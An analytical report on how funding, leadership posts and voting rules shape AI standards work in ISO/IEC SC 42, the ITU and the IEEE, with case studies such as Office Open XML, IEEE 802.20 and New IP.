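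AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, appear mainly in plans. In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's data group hoped to work on data and context management for agents within a year. The applications group planned to look for possible projects on agents within three years. WG 5, which China convenes, listed artificial general intelligence as a possible topic for work at least five years away. Companies already use agents for tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a standard started in 2028 and finished three years later would come very late.

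China has since taken up related subjects. People's Daily Overseas Edition reports a Chinese proposal for an international standard on the security of services that run large models. It covers prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), poisoned context and leaks between customers, all of which are serious problems for agents. In July 2026 China also registered a preliminary project on helping people with impaired vision to use agents. The first concerns security and the second usability, and neither addresses agents that pursue the wrong goal.

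The gaps could have several explanations. Testing methods for dangerous capabilities change quickly, and a committee that needs three years to agree on a text might standardize a method that is already out of date. Governments may also prefer to keep details of weapons-related tests secret. The people who know most about these tests mainly work for a few AI companies and government institutes, which have not been prominent in SC 42.

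Alibaba is the clearest exception. It develops some of the leading openly available models, and one of its employees leads the project on generative AI risks, the international document closest to frontier AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were missing from the 2024 American roster, although the minutes of India's mirror committee list a Google India employee. The project is led by someone from a Chinese developer at least partly because no American developer offered to lead such a project.

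MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, could help fill the gap. At Versailles, SC 42 approved a liaison with it and named five representatives, from Canada, Japan, Luxembourg and the United States. A benchmark that several developers already use would give SC 42 something more concrete to standardise than a list of risks.

Government AI safety institutes are harder to find in the records. SC 42's 2025 plan lists the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC among the organisations the committee had approached, but no safety institute. Institute staff could still be in national delegations. NIST, which houses the American institute, has sent people to SC 42, so a researcher should record which part of NIST each expert works for. An expert from its data science staff would be little evidence that the institute takes part.

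### Do different funders choose different topics?

The 27 editor posts that SC 42 renewed at Versailles allow a rough comparison, in which trustworthiness includes safety, testing, ethics and quality.

| Editor's country | Posts | On trustworthiness | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 1 | Controllability |
| India | 2 | 2 | Benchmarking, verification |
| Japan and South Korea | 7 | 3 | Human oversight, explainability, testing |
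| European countries | 11 | 5 | Impact assessment, bias, transparency, robustness, ethics |
| Canada and Australia | 3 | 1 | Quality models |
| United States | 2 | 0 | |

Chinese local governments often pay for results, while European experts depend mainly on their employers. Yet the shares are similar, at 50% for China and 45% for the European countries. China's figure is based on only two documents, so counting one differently would change it to 0% or 100%. In SESEC's longer list of Chinese-led documents, the share is 18% (2 of 11). That list includes much of China's work on computing methods, which the Versailles renewals mostly leave out.

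Country is also a crude substitute for funding. A proper comparison would classify each document by who paid its editor, but too few of the editors' employers are known to do this. With 12 trustworthiness documents spread across at least three kinds of funding, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

None of the Chinese reward schemes with published amounts pays extra for a standard because it concerns safety. A company choosing between a document on server performance and one on deceptive models would earn the same maximum for either, and the server document would probably be quicker to finish. An employer-funded expert faces a similar choice if the employer cares mainly about its products.

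India's records show another way a national committee's priorities can shape the work. BIS's October 2024 list shows seven Indian experts contributing to the verification document, which India had proposed. Five of them worked for companies. Several people had volunteered to work on human oversight and functional safety, which other countries led, but BIS recorded no active Indian contributor on either.

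## Testing whether money changed the outcome

The claim that money decides which AI safety standards advance depends on four steps: funding raises participation, greater participation leads to more committee posts, people in those posts steer the committee's topics, and the topics they choose serve the funder. Each step needs its own evidence, because a government could send many experts to meetings without changing any standard.

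| Step | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Funding raises participation | A rise after a reward starts or grows, compared with similar companies that could not claim it | Dated reward rules and rising Chinese numbers, which researchers have to match company by company |
| Participation wins posts | The chances of frequent and infrequent participants, allowing for skill | A large study of two other standards bodies |
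| Posts steer topics | A group's topics before and after a post changes hands | A few cases, such as smart cities |
| Topics serve the funder | Requirements in the final text that favour the funder's products or policies | Mostly drafts, with few final texts |

Any effect of funding will probably shrink at each step between adding experts to a committee and changing its work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scheme brings in 20 additional experts. If one in ten wins a post, one in four of those posts leads to a changed topic, and half of the changed topics suit the funder, the scheme produces an average of 0.25 changed topics that suit the funder.

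### Why a rising trend doesn't identify a cause

The most precise trend comes from the ITU. Exovera analyzed work items from 2017 to 2022 using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with another variable. Among items that list any supporting member, the chance that a new one had a Chinese supporter rose from 60% to 78% in five years. If there were no real trend, random variation would produce one this steep less than once in a thousand tries.

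The other variable in the model was the date, not the size of a subsidy. Anything that grew steadily over those years would fit the figures equally well, including Chinese companies' research budgets or how often they filled in the supporters field.

A change in how new items are split between study groups could produce the whole rise. Suppose Chinese organisations back 50% of new items in one study group and 90% in another. If the second group's share of new items grows from 25% to 70%, the overall share they back rises from 60% to 78%, even though their support hasn't changed in either group.

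The list of supporters also makes rewards a less likely explanation. Huawei backed 42% of the items with any Chinese supporter, and a city's reward is trivial for a company of that size. Rewards should matter more to small companies, so a researcher could check whether support from small companies grew fastest. SESEC dates one set of Shenzhen reward rules to October 2019. If those rules raised the payment for ITU work, a jump in support from the city's smaller companies soon afterwards would be much better evidence that rewards mattered than a national trend would be.

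### Other explanations for China's rise

Gong and Zhang report that the number of international standards China had developed grew from 13 before 2000 to 182 in 2015, and they credit the country's research, market reforms and regional cooperation. Stronger research would give Chinese experts more to propose, whether or not they received a reward.

However, research and public money are hard to separate. In *Cooperation and Contestation* (2024), Fuchs links the national industrial plans Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus to a substantial increase in state funding for research on technical standards. A company could therefore have received money both for the research behind a proposal and as a reward for the finished standard.

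Research strength doesn't explain SC 42's leadership well either. If it did, the United States, home to several leading AI developers, would probably have more than one of the committee's own 11 convenors. *Strategic technology competition revisited* (Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, 2025), a study of China's policy documents on AI standards and its wider innovation system, argues that weaknesses in basic AI research still limit Chinese companies' ability to set standards through market success. If that is right, China might seek influence in committees partly to make up for this limit.

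A large home market gives a country another advantage, because foreign companies want to sell there, but this advantage has limits. Zhu and colleagues recount that China planned in 2003 to require WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks, in every wireless device sold in the country. The United States and others objected, China compromised, and Wi-Fi became the global standard. Market size gives China even less direct power in SC 42, where it has one vote.

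Other countries' absence has a clearer effect. An IEC staff member in Geneva told 孙振民 (2025, *中国参与国际标准的全球治理*) that many Western multinationals had cut their investment in international standards while Chinese participants increased theirs. At the ITU, China's share of contributions rose by about 25 percentage points between 2012 and 2021, and about a fifth of that rise came from other members submitting less.

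Chinese participants have also become better at standards work. Fuchs describes a Chinese-German programme on manufacturing standards, begun in 2015, whose Chinese participants wanted to learn the rules, overcome language barriers and improve their technical knowledge. A German expert said in 2020 that they had begun to share ideas they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Such training could raise both the number and the quality of proposals, an effect that a study of rewards alone would miss.

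### Do experts win posts through skill or their employers?

The best statistical evidence on leadership posts comes from two other standards bodies, 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). People take part in 3GPP as representatives of its members, while anyone can join the IETF as an individual. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) uses data on about 43,000 people and 310,000 attendance records from 1994 to 2019.

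For each new working group chair or vice-chair, Baron and Kanevskaia compared the person appointed with others who had attended in the previous year. Experience and expertise mattered most. At 3GPP, each additional group meeting a person had attended that year raised their odds of appointment by about 77%. Patents also helped at 3GPP, while writing technical documents and posting often on the group's mailing list helped at the IETF.

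Employers had a clear effect only at the IETF, where someone at one of the five most active companies had about twice the odds of a similar person at another company in the top 20. At 3GPP, the advantage of working for a leading company was no longer statistically clear after controlling for experience and expertise.

People who change employers provide a stronger test, because much of their ability stays the same. Baron and Kanevskaia followed 5,250 such changes, then looked separately at those caused by a merger, takeover or spin-off, since an engineer's prospects of becoming a chair are unlikely to cause these events. Joining a top-five company still seemed to help people become chairs at the IETF, although the evidence from mergers and similar events was weaker. They found no consistent benefit at 3GPP.

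These results don't rule out the influence of money, because employers pay for much of the experience that helps people win posts. The average 3GPP chair had attended 113 meetings, compared with 57 for the average attendee. If a subsidy let an engineer attend 50 more meetings and then become a chair, researchers who compared only people with equal experience would attribute the appointment to the engineer's skill and miss the subsidy's effect.

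Experience also takes years to build, so attendance can grow long before leadership does. Between 2014 and 2017, people living in China made up 19% of 3GPP attendees but only 8% of chairs and vice-chairs. By October 2025, according to 孙振民, organisations that had joined through China's telecoms standards association held about 34% of these posts. The 8% is based on where people lived and the 34% on how their organisations joined, but the difference is large enough to suggest that posts eventually followed participation.

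Baron and Kanevskaia's research centre received money from Qualcomm and Intel, both among the 20 most active companies in the study. The results may also not apply to SC 42, which chooses its convenors differently. But they suggest testing whether SC 42's convenors and editors had attended more meetings than the colleagues who were passed over.

Ireland has three of SC 42's own 11 convenors and China has one, which is hard to explain by subsidies alone. Huawei employs one of Ireland's three convenors and Ireland's standards body probably employs another, so salaries seem to matter more here than rewards for published standards. Market size explains Ireland's posts no better, because its home market is small.

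Experience seems to explain Ireland's posts better. Its WG 3 convenor has led the group since 2018, and its finance group convenor was already WG 3's secretary. Ireland's case shows that a country can win posts without generous rewards or a large market, though rewards may still matter elsewhere. Someone still had to pay for the years these experts spent becoming well known.

### Do many proposals add up to influence?

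A company that submits 100 proposals and gets 10% of them accepted has 10 successes, while one that submits 30 and gets 40% accepted has 12. Counting only the proposals submitted would make the first company look more than three times as influential.

Exovera cites experts who complained that many proposals from Chinese representatives neither addressed real problems nor offered real solutions, and often weren't technical. If rewards encourage such proposals, they could raise participation without giving China more influence. The rewards could even reduce China's influence, because other members may start to doubt its good proposals too. Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals have met more scepticism in international standards bodies, but attribute this to rivalry with the United States rather than to poor quality.

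But Exovera also found that Chinese editors wrote or led documents that later work depends on. Editors from the Chinese company Fiberhome wrote the ITU's vocabulary for smart cities, and Chinese editors led all of its standards on measuring how well smart cities perform. Chinese experts also wrote the ISO and IEC reference architecture for the internet of things, which describes the main parts of an internet of things system and how they fit together. In SC 42, the Chinese company iFlytek led an overview of AI's computational methods.

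The reference architecture fits the four-step claim especially poorly because China held no formal leadership posts in the relevant ISO working groups. Its experts evidently influenced the subject by drafting. Counting only convenors would have missed this influence, and counting every document equally would have given the architecture no more weight than a minor amendment.

Huawei is another exception to the complaints about quality. 孙振民 cites figures showing that 3GPP accepted 39% of the company's 5G submissions between 2016 and 2024, the highest rate of any participant. Acceptance is a better measure than volume, but it counts a small correction the same as a major design choice. For AI standards, a researcher could count how many later documents use a definition or method, and measure how much other countries changed it before publication.

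Some participants doubt that much can be learned from counts of any kind. Exovera cites the view that being a trusted member of a committee may matter more than votes, written proposals or attendance. This fits Baron and Kanevskaia's finding that people who become chairs have usually spent years working with the other members.

Companies can hire people who already have that trust, as Huawei may have done with WG 3's convenor. But Baron and Kanevskaia point out that these experts' value depends on their reputation among colleagues, so they may be reluctant to push an employer's interests against those of the group. A sponsor could therefore pay for a post and get little control over the topics.

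### What studies of Chinese companies measure

Interviews suggest that rewards may be too small to change much. 孙振民, who also interviewed standards experts in Beijing, argues that China's financial support for international standards remains inadequate and that organisations find it easier to get money for domestic ones. Under city rules, international standards earn larger rewards than domestic ones, but the work is harder and takes longer, so the larger reward can still be too small.

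Several statistical studies test related questions:

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate innovation | Listed companies, 2010–2024 | Before and after a national pilot of standards reform | Better innovation |
| Green innovation | 278 cities, 2012–2022 | Before and after the pilot, which cities joined at different times | More green innovation |
| National standards | High-tech listed companies, 2010–2023 | Companies' innovation and their part in drafting standards | Better innovation |
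| Exports | Industrial companies, 1998–2013 | Companies that did and did not help write standards | Export growth 8.6% higher on average in the same year |

The first two, *How Does Standardization Affect the Quality of Corporate Innovation?* and *Standardization Governance and Urban Green Innovation*, show that researchers can use local differences within China to test a policy. But the pilot changed how places manage standards rather than rewarding them for each standard, and neither study measures influence in an international committee.

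The other two studies bear more directly on the last step of the claim, that standards serve those who help write them. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Participating in National Standard Development and Its Impact on the Innovation Performance*, found that companies' innovation improved when they helped draft national standards. In *标准制定、质量信号与出口增长*, 崔晓敏, 高恺琳 and 余淼杰 found that the export benefit of writing a standard lasted one to three years, and they argue that doing so signals a company's quality to buyers. That benefit could come from reputation alone, even if the company never changed the text in its own favour.

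Successful companies may also be more likely to join committees. These studies try to allow for such differences, but they can't show that a subsidy persuaded a company to take part.

### Comparing companies before and after a reward rises

A stronger test would compare companies in cities that raised their rewards at different times. The outcome could be the number of documents that 100 similar companies submit to international committees each year. All the figures in this example are invented:

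| City | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which raises its reward in 2020 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| B, which raises its reward in 2023 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| C, which never raises it | 4 | 6 | 7 |

After 2020, companies in City A submit five more documents a year. Companies in Cities B and C each submit two more without a larger reward, so the estimated effect in A is three. After 2023, B gains four and C gains one, so the estimated effect in B is also three. Two matching results from different years are more convincing than one because a single national event is less likely to explain both.

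The method assumes that, without the larger reward, A's document count would have grown at the same rate as B's and C's. A researcher can't observe this, but can check whether the three counts were growing at similar rates before 2020. City A is also a poor comparison for B after 2023, because A's companies may still be responding to their own reward. If A had gained three documents after 2023 instead of one, comparing B with A would have reduced the apparent effect from three documents to one.

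Relabelling could make the effect look larger than it is. If two of City A's five additional documents exist only because companies split work they would have submitted anyway, the real increase is three, and the effect falls from three to one. Researchers should therefore count documents using committee records rather than lists of awards, and treat the parts of a split document as one.

Companies might also move to collect the money. If a company that submits one document a year moves its registration from C to A, A's gain rises to six and C's falls to one. Comparing the two cities would then give an effect of five instead of three, even though the move produced no new documents. This is a realistic risk, since Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局) pays Nanshan district's top-up only to organisations registered there. Assigning every company to the city where it was registered before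 the reward rose would solve the problem.

The effects of other industrial policies are harder to remove from the estimate. Hangzhou's rules combine rewards for international standards with support for projects in AI, humanoid robots and other favoured industries. In Shanghai's Jiading district, the market regulator (上海市嘉定区市场监督管理局) limits its standards funding to applicants that fit the district's industrial priorities. National programmes such as Made in China 2025 add to the difficulty. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) used a before-and-after comparison to study how that plan affected companies' subsidies, research and patents. If City A had started an AI grant programme in 2020, the estimate of three would include the effects of both the grants and the reward.

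Some local rules pay only certain companies, which helps separate the effect of the subsidy from that of other policies. A Heilongjiang province scheme, translated by SESEC, pays RMB 500,000 for leading an international standard, but only to private companies and "time-honoured" brands. Suppose City A had a similar rule, and its private companies gained five documents while its state-owned ones gained two. In City C, which had no such rule, private companies gained two and state-owned ones gained one. The estimated effect would be (5 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 2 documents. This calculation removes the effect of any policy that helped both kinds of company equally, but the estimate would still be wrong if the AI grants favoured private companies.

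The timing of any increase can also help show whether subsidies had an effect. In September 2025, Xiamen's regulator, 厦门市市场监督管理局, issued rules that reward both accepted proposals and published standards. If these rules increased the earlier rewards and companies responded, accepted proposals should rise first, and publications about three years later. An immediate jump in publications would suggest relabelling or work already under way.

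SC 42 alone is too small for this test. It started only 17 projects in the year to September 2025, which, spread across dozens of cities, would give almost no information about any one reward. A researcher would need to combine records from ISO, the IEC and the ITU, then check whether the additional work included AI safety or was mainly on easier subjects.

Even a successful test of this kind would show only whether funding affects participation. To test whether leadership posts influence a group's choice of topics, a researcher could compare the topics a group took up in the three years before and after a change of convenor, or of the convenor's employer, with those of a group whose convenor stayed in the same job. WG 1 passed from a Canadian convenor to an Irish one in 2025, and WG 3's convenor joined Huawei in 2021. With so few changes to study, the comparison could reveal a large shift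 towards a sponsor's interests but would probably miss a small one.

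## Checking whether the rules against dominance work

A sponsor that pays for experts and proposals can change a standard only if it also gets past the rules meant to stop one interest from controlling a committee. ISO and the IEC rely mainly on giving each country one vote. The ITU relies on agreement among its members. The IEEE defines dominance and can count the votes of the people or companies responsible for it as one vote.

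### How many countries can stop an SC 42 project

SC 42 works under the Directives that took effect on 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) explains that this edition also replaces JTC 1's own supplement, so anyone checking an older ballot needs the rules that applied when it was held.

Each country has one vote and cannot vote on another's behalf. A proposal for a new standard or technical specification needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and must also meet the five-expert rule. According to ISO/IEC, the draft of a full standard passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without reasons.

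The number of votes needed to stop a project therefore depends on the type of document:

| Ballot | Requirement | Votes against that stop it, if 40 P-members vote | If all 49 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standard or technical specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 14 | 17 |
| Draft of a full standard, if only P-members vote | No more than a quarter against | 11 | 13 |
| Draft of a technical specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 14 | 17 |
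| Technical report | More than half of P-members voting | 20 | 25 |

If 40 votes are cast, a new project can pass with 13 against, because the 27 in favour make up 67.5%. With 14 against, the share in favour falls to 65% and the proposal fails. The rules allow up to a quarter of the votes to be against the draft of a full standard, so it takes 11 to stop it.

The figure of 11 holds only if nobody outside SC 42 votes, and every national body in ISO and the IEC may vote on such a draft. If 12 outside countries voted yes, opponents would need 14 votes to block the draft instead of 11. Outside countries can also block a draft that most P-members support. If 35 of the 40 P-members (88%) vote yes and the other five vote no, but eight of ten outside countries also vote no, the draft fails because 13 of the 50 votes (26%) are negative.

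Much of SC 42's safety work is not subject to the quarter test. Ten of the 17 trustworthiness projects traced earlier are technical specifications, including those on controllability, generative AI risks and reliability. Only P-members' votes decide these, and opponents need more than a third of those votes to block one, compared with more than a quarter of all votes cast for a full standard.

This arithmetic helps explain why the objections at Versailles had so little effect. The most disputed request drew four objections and four abstentions. If 40 P-members had taken part in the ballot, with four against, four abstaining and the rest in favour, the opponents would have needed nine more votes to defeat it.

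Money can also affect the result by determining who abstains. The Directives encourage a national body to abstain if it has no expert input or cannot agree on a position at home. If 15 of SC 42's 49 P-members abstained, 23 votes, less than half the membership, could approve a new project. Countries that cannot afford experts would still have the right to vote, but they would leave the decision to countries that can.

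The five-expert rule is a stronger obstacle, but sponsors get a second chance to meet it. If a proposal wins enough votes but too few experts, its proposer has two weeks to request another ballot, in which countries have four weeks to commit more experts. A government or company could use that time to pay for the missing experts, as long as they came from countries that had voted yes. The rule also applies after approval, so if too few countries still have experts on the project, the convenor must report it, and a new call for experts follows.

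### Neutral officers and limited appeals

The Directives allow a person to chair a committee for at most nine years in total. JTC 1 appointed SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, in 2017, so he should have to be replaced by about the end of 2026, or in 2027 if his term began later. ANSI, as the secretariat, nominates the successor, and two-thirds of the JTC 1 members voting must approve. The rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. Researchers will soon be able to check whether ANSI did so, and who employs its nominee.

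Convenors face no such limit, but before a convenor's term ends, the committee manager must give other candidates at least six weeks to come forward. If there is more than one candidate, the committee chooses. This gives challengers a chance, but only if their employers will pay for the work.

The Directives require officers to set aside their national position but not their employer's, so the neutrality rule covers the WG 3 convenor's Irish seat but not their job at Huawei. The main procedures also do not require experts to say who pays them.

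Two lesser-known rules could limit large delegations. A committee may cap the number of experts each member appoints to a working group. Convenors should also look for inactive experts, whom ISO and the IEC can remove and bar from that group for a year. If SC 42 applied the second rule consistently, its list of 800 registered experts would better reflect who takes part.

A P-member that thinks SC 42 has broken the rules can appeal to JTC 1 within eight weeks, and then to the technical management boards and the governing councils. It can also appeal on the grounds that a decision harms trade, safety, health or the environment. But appeals about proposals and drafts must raise a question of principle or a risk to ISO's or the IEC's reputation. Companies and individual experts cannot appeal, so an expert who loses an argument in a country's mirror committee needs that same country to appeal.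 Work on the document continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

### Two supporters from one country at the ITU

The ITU approves most technical standards through a fast process in which members can comment before approval. Standards that touch on regulation go through a slower process, in which at least 70% of the states that reply must agree to consider the text and no state at the meeting may oppose it. ITU-T's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* still lists the 2022 version of the rules of procedure, so the 2024 assembly did not revise them.

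One government can therefore block a text on regulation. This protects minorities from dominance, but it also lets a single country block a safety requirement that everyone else wants.

ITU study group chairs and vice-chairs can serve no more than two consecutive terms in the same post, but rapporteurs and editors have no fixed limit. The draft revision of the ITU's working methods prepared for its advisory group (ITU-T, 2026) links a rapporteur's appointment to the work that needs doing rather than to the four-year study period. Like ISO and the IEC, the ITU limits its most visible posts more strictly than those most directly involved in drafting standards.

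Members have argued for years about how much support a new work item needs. A submission to ITU-T in 2016 warned that mandatory requirements would burden members and discourage them from taking part. It also argued that the ITU should not copy JTC 1, which decides by ballot, because the ITU decides by consensus. A later proposal to ITU-T called for at least two members to commit to contributing, arguing that it made no sense to start work that interested only its author.

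By January 2026 members agreed on two supporters but not on whether both could come from the same country. ITU-T's *Draft Report of RG-WM meeting "Working Methods* (2026) lists who took each side:

| Position | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Any two members | Brazil, China, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei |
| Two members from different countries | Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, United States, Apple, Broadcom, Ericsson, Nokia |

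Those who wanted supporters from different countries argued that an international body should write international standards. The other side did not want to make it harder to start work. An earlier Chinese contribution to ITU-T had argued that having supporters was only a condition for starting, and that the meeting's consensus should decide.

The meeting settled on two members, with no condition on their countries. An Ericsson Canada employee chaired the discussion, but in this case Ericsson did not get the stricter rule it had wanted.

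The compromise matters for AI because at least six of the 11 AI work items with Chinese editors would have needed a foreign partner under the stricter rule. Exovera found in 2022 that most of the 11 had only Chinese editors and supporters. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT, 2020) wrote in a draft that a new focus group should normally have four supporters from different states. Focus groups only explore a subject, so discussing an AI topic could take more international support than starting to write a standard on it.

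But even the stricter rule would have a gap. The ITU counts Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei as American, so the two companies could qualify as supporters from different countries. Nokia and Nokia USA could do the same. The rule would work better if it required two supporters from different countries and different corporate groups.

Other parts of the draft could reduce the number of weak proposals. Each supporter would have to commit experts, and study groups would normally discontinue items that received no contributions for 18 months. Reports would also have to include the reasons a meeting refused a work item.

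ITU-T's *Working methods for study groups of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* (2023) lists the revision as "determined", the stage before approval, on 30 January 2026. Governments can reopen the argument about supporters at the advisory group's next meeting, which runs from 11 to 15 January 2027, according to ITU-T's *WP2.TSAG Meeting Documents*.

### How the IEEE defines dominance

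IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, the rules of the IEEE's standards arm, cover two kinds of dominance. In the first, a person, organisation or type of interest uses superior strength or representation to prevent fair consideration of other views. In the second, it has enough influence to delay the work. The second kind is important for AI safety because a company that opposes a standard can gain as much from delaying it as another company can from controlling its text.

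IEEE SA requires participants to disclose their affiliations, including anyone who requested their participation or will pay for it later. Those who don't comply can lose their right to take part, even if a confidentiality agreement bars them from disclosing. IEEE SA also tells its committees to check that the group voting on a standard is balanced.

The committee overseeing a project must report suspected dominance, but only the IEEE's Standards Board can rule on it. The default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominant party as one vote. Suppose a motion needs 75% to pass, and 60 people vote on it. If 20 people who work for the same company vote against it and the other 40 vote for it, it fails with 67%. If the company's 20 votes are counted as one, it passes with 40 of 41 votes, or 98%.

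The remedy depends on honest disclosure. If 14 of those 20 people were consultants hiding the same client, the IEEE could merge only the other six votes into one. That would leave 15 votes against, and the motion would fail with 73% approval.

In company projects, each organisation's representative must declare that no other member knowingly represents the organisation's interests, and that the organisation isn't knowingly funding someone else to influence the vote. The IEEE treats two organisations as one if either owns more than half of the other or can appoint most of its board. A company that owns exactly half of a joint venture could therefore have a say in two votes, unless the declaration about interests prevented it.

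IEEE SA's *Dominance FAQs* also gives chairs early warning signs of dominance, such as people who arrive just in time to vote, groups that always vote together, and papers with a very large number of authors. Chairs can respond by allowing more time for debate, asking people to explain their votes and recording how they voted. These signs would help assess the claims of bloc voting discussed earlier, although engineers may also vote together because they agree.

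The IEEE hears appeals only about procedure. Its Standards Board will not reconsider a technical decision or consider a claim based solely on ethics. Someone who thinks an AI standard is unfair to the people it affects would therefore have to show that the working group broke a rule.

### Microsoft's document format in JTC 1

The best-known test of the ISO and IEC rules concerned Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for Office documents. The industry body Ecma International submitted it to JTC 1 for fast-track approval, which skipped the usual committee drafting. IBM and other Microsoft competitors backed a rival format that was already an international standard.

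The voting tests were the same as those for a full standard today:

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | At most a quarter |

Eleven countries became P-members of JTC 1 in the months before the first vote, and nine of them voted yes. Of the other 22 P-members, only eight did. Critics accused Microsoft of packing the committee, but the draft failed even with the newcomers' support.

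The late arrivals did not decide the second vote either, since the longer-standing members approved the draft by a majority of more than two-thirds. The main change was that seven established members, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, switched from no to yes after Ecma proposed changes to the text. The international rules had limited the effect of late arrivals, but they did not cover how each country reached its position.

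In Sweden, for example, companies could join the national working group by paying a fee, and more than 20 did so shortly before the vote, many of them Microsoft partners. The group voted 25 to 6 in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, an offer the company later called a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once. It had no time to hold another, so Sweden abstained.

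The ban on double voting therefore caught the problem. If every new company had voted only once, the result might have stood. A national standards body can also overrule its technical committee, because the vote belongs to the national body. Norway's did so in 2008, voting yes despite opposition from most of its committee, and 13 committee members later resigned.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed after the second vote, delaying publication. The ISO and IEC technical management boards declined to take the appeals further, and the standard came out in November 2008.

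The sudden growth in membership also harmed other work. Several countries that had joined the subcommittee on document formats did not vote on its later drafts, so ballots fell short of the minimum turnout. ISO and the IEC now demote a P-member that fails to vote on a proposal or draft and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks. A demoted member can become a P-member again after a year.

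That rule applies only after a country misses a vote, and countries can still join a committee at any time. Suppose all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted on a draft technical specification and 17 opposed it. The draft would fail because only 65% voted yes, short of the required two-thirds. If two more countries had joined in time to vote yes, it would have passed with exactly two-thirds. For a full standard, where at most a quarter of votes can be negative, supporters would need 19 more yes votes to overcome the same 17 opponents. Packing the committee is therefore much harder for full standards, but most of the AI safety documents traced earlier are technical specifications.

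### The IEEE's suspended wireless group

IEEE 802.20 was a working group on mobile broadband in which each individual had a vote. Competitors complained that Qualcomm and its allies had too much influence, and the trade press reported that the chair had worked as a consultant for Qualcomm. In June 2006 the IEEE's Standards Board suspended the group until October, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance.

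The board then replaced the group's officers and required participants to disclose their affiliations. In July 2007 the IEEE also switched the group to one vote per organisation. The IEEE approved the group's standard in June 2008.

The IEEE case is the strongest evidence that a rule against dominance can work. The IEEE investigated, stopped the meetings and removed the advantage of sending more voters. But it acted more than three years after the group began, when the industry was already adopting other technologies, and the standard saw little use. Rivals who had wanted to stop the standard may have been satisfied with the delay, so companies can also use a dominance complaint to hold back a competitor.

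Company voting would stop a large developer from filling a meeting with its employees, but academics and campaigners would lose their individual votes unless an organisation paid to represent them. That loss would matter for AI ethics because most of the IEEE's ethics work takes place in projects where individuals vote.

### New IP at the ITU

In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU study New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. They argued that future uses, such as holographic calls and remotely controlled machines, would need a different kind of network. The Internet Engineering Task Force replied that engineers could adapt the existing protocols, and that the bodies maintaining those protocols should do the work. Several Western governments also feared that the design would give states more control over users.

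The ITU needed consensus to take up the work, and members did not reach it. By the end of 2020 the plan had stalled without a vote. Supporters later presented related ideas under other names.

In the case of New IP, consensus worked against a large company with strong state backing, but only because governments and technical organisations noticed the proposal and sent people to object. A minor work item on AI would attract much less scrutiny. The ITU almost never formally rejects a work item, so New IP is a poor guide to how the ITU treats ordinary proposals.

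The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Suspected problem | Rule that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office Open XML | Late-joining countries | Two-thirds and quarter tests | Failed in 2007, passed in 2008 after other countries changed their votes |
| Swedish vote on the same format | Late-joining companies | One vote per participant | Annulled because of a double vote |
| IEEE 802.20 | Hidden affiliation and many allied voters | Ban on dominance | Suspension, new officers and one vote per organisation |
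| New IP | State and company promoting a joint plan | Consensus | No agreement to start the work |

### Complaints in AI committees

There is no publicly known appeal against an SC 42 decision, and no publicly known ruling on dominance in an IEEE AI committee. SC 42's members have recorded objections to new projects, but these are not appeals. The closest equivalent at the ITU is the dispute over draft facial recognition standards, in which critics complained about who was missing from the meetings rather than about a broken rule.

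The lack of cases is weak evidence that there is no dominance. Appeals in ISO and the IEC are slow, and only national bodies can bring them. To appeal, a national body has to accuse colleagues whose votes it may need later, so it may be easier to wait for the next draft and submit comments. People without a seat on a national committee have no one to appeal for them.

A researcher looking for a case should start with JTC 1's document register, because appeals against SC 42 go to JTC 1. The minutes of the IEEE Standards Board would show any finding of dominance. The most useful things to look for in ITU reports are refused work items and unresolved objections. The search should include failed complaints, since counting only successful ones would make the rules look better than they are.

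### What the rules miss

The rules work best against problems that are easy to see in a single vote. They do much less about advantages that build up over several years of meetings:

| Advantage | ISO and IEC | ITU | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra voters from one company | One vote per country, but national bodies run their own committees | Consensus | Can merge the votes |
| A hidden employer or sponsor | No disclosure duty in the main procedures | Contributions name the member that submits them | Disclosure, with loss of rights for those who don't comply |
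| One company in several delegations | No limit by company | No limit by corporate group in the draft rule on supporters | Limits on shared ownership and funding in company projects |
| Many proposals | Experts needed from five countries | Two supporters under the draft rule | At least three voting members in a company project |
| Long service as a convenor or rapporteur | No maximum | No fixed maximum | No maximum in the dominance rules |
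| Money to attend | Free meetings, with online access where possible | Online access to most sessions, but not to decisions | No fee to join an individual working group |

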